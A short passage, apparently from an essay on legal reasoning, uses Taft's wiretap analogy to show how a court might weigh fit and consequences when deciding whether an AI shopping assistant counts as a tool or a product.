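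For a judge choosing an analogy, that advice means considering both how closely the analogy fits and what consequences it would have. Taft's comparison with ordinary listening fitted the agents' actions fairly well, since they had only listened, but it also meant that no judge needed to approve the next wiretap. A court deciding whether the shopping assistant is a tool or a product could ask the lawyers what each answer would lead developers to build and who could still stop the software afterwards. It could also record the facts about the technology it relied on, so that a later judge can tell when they have changed.
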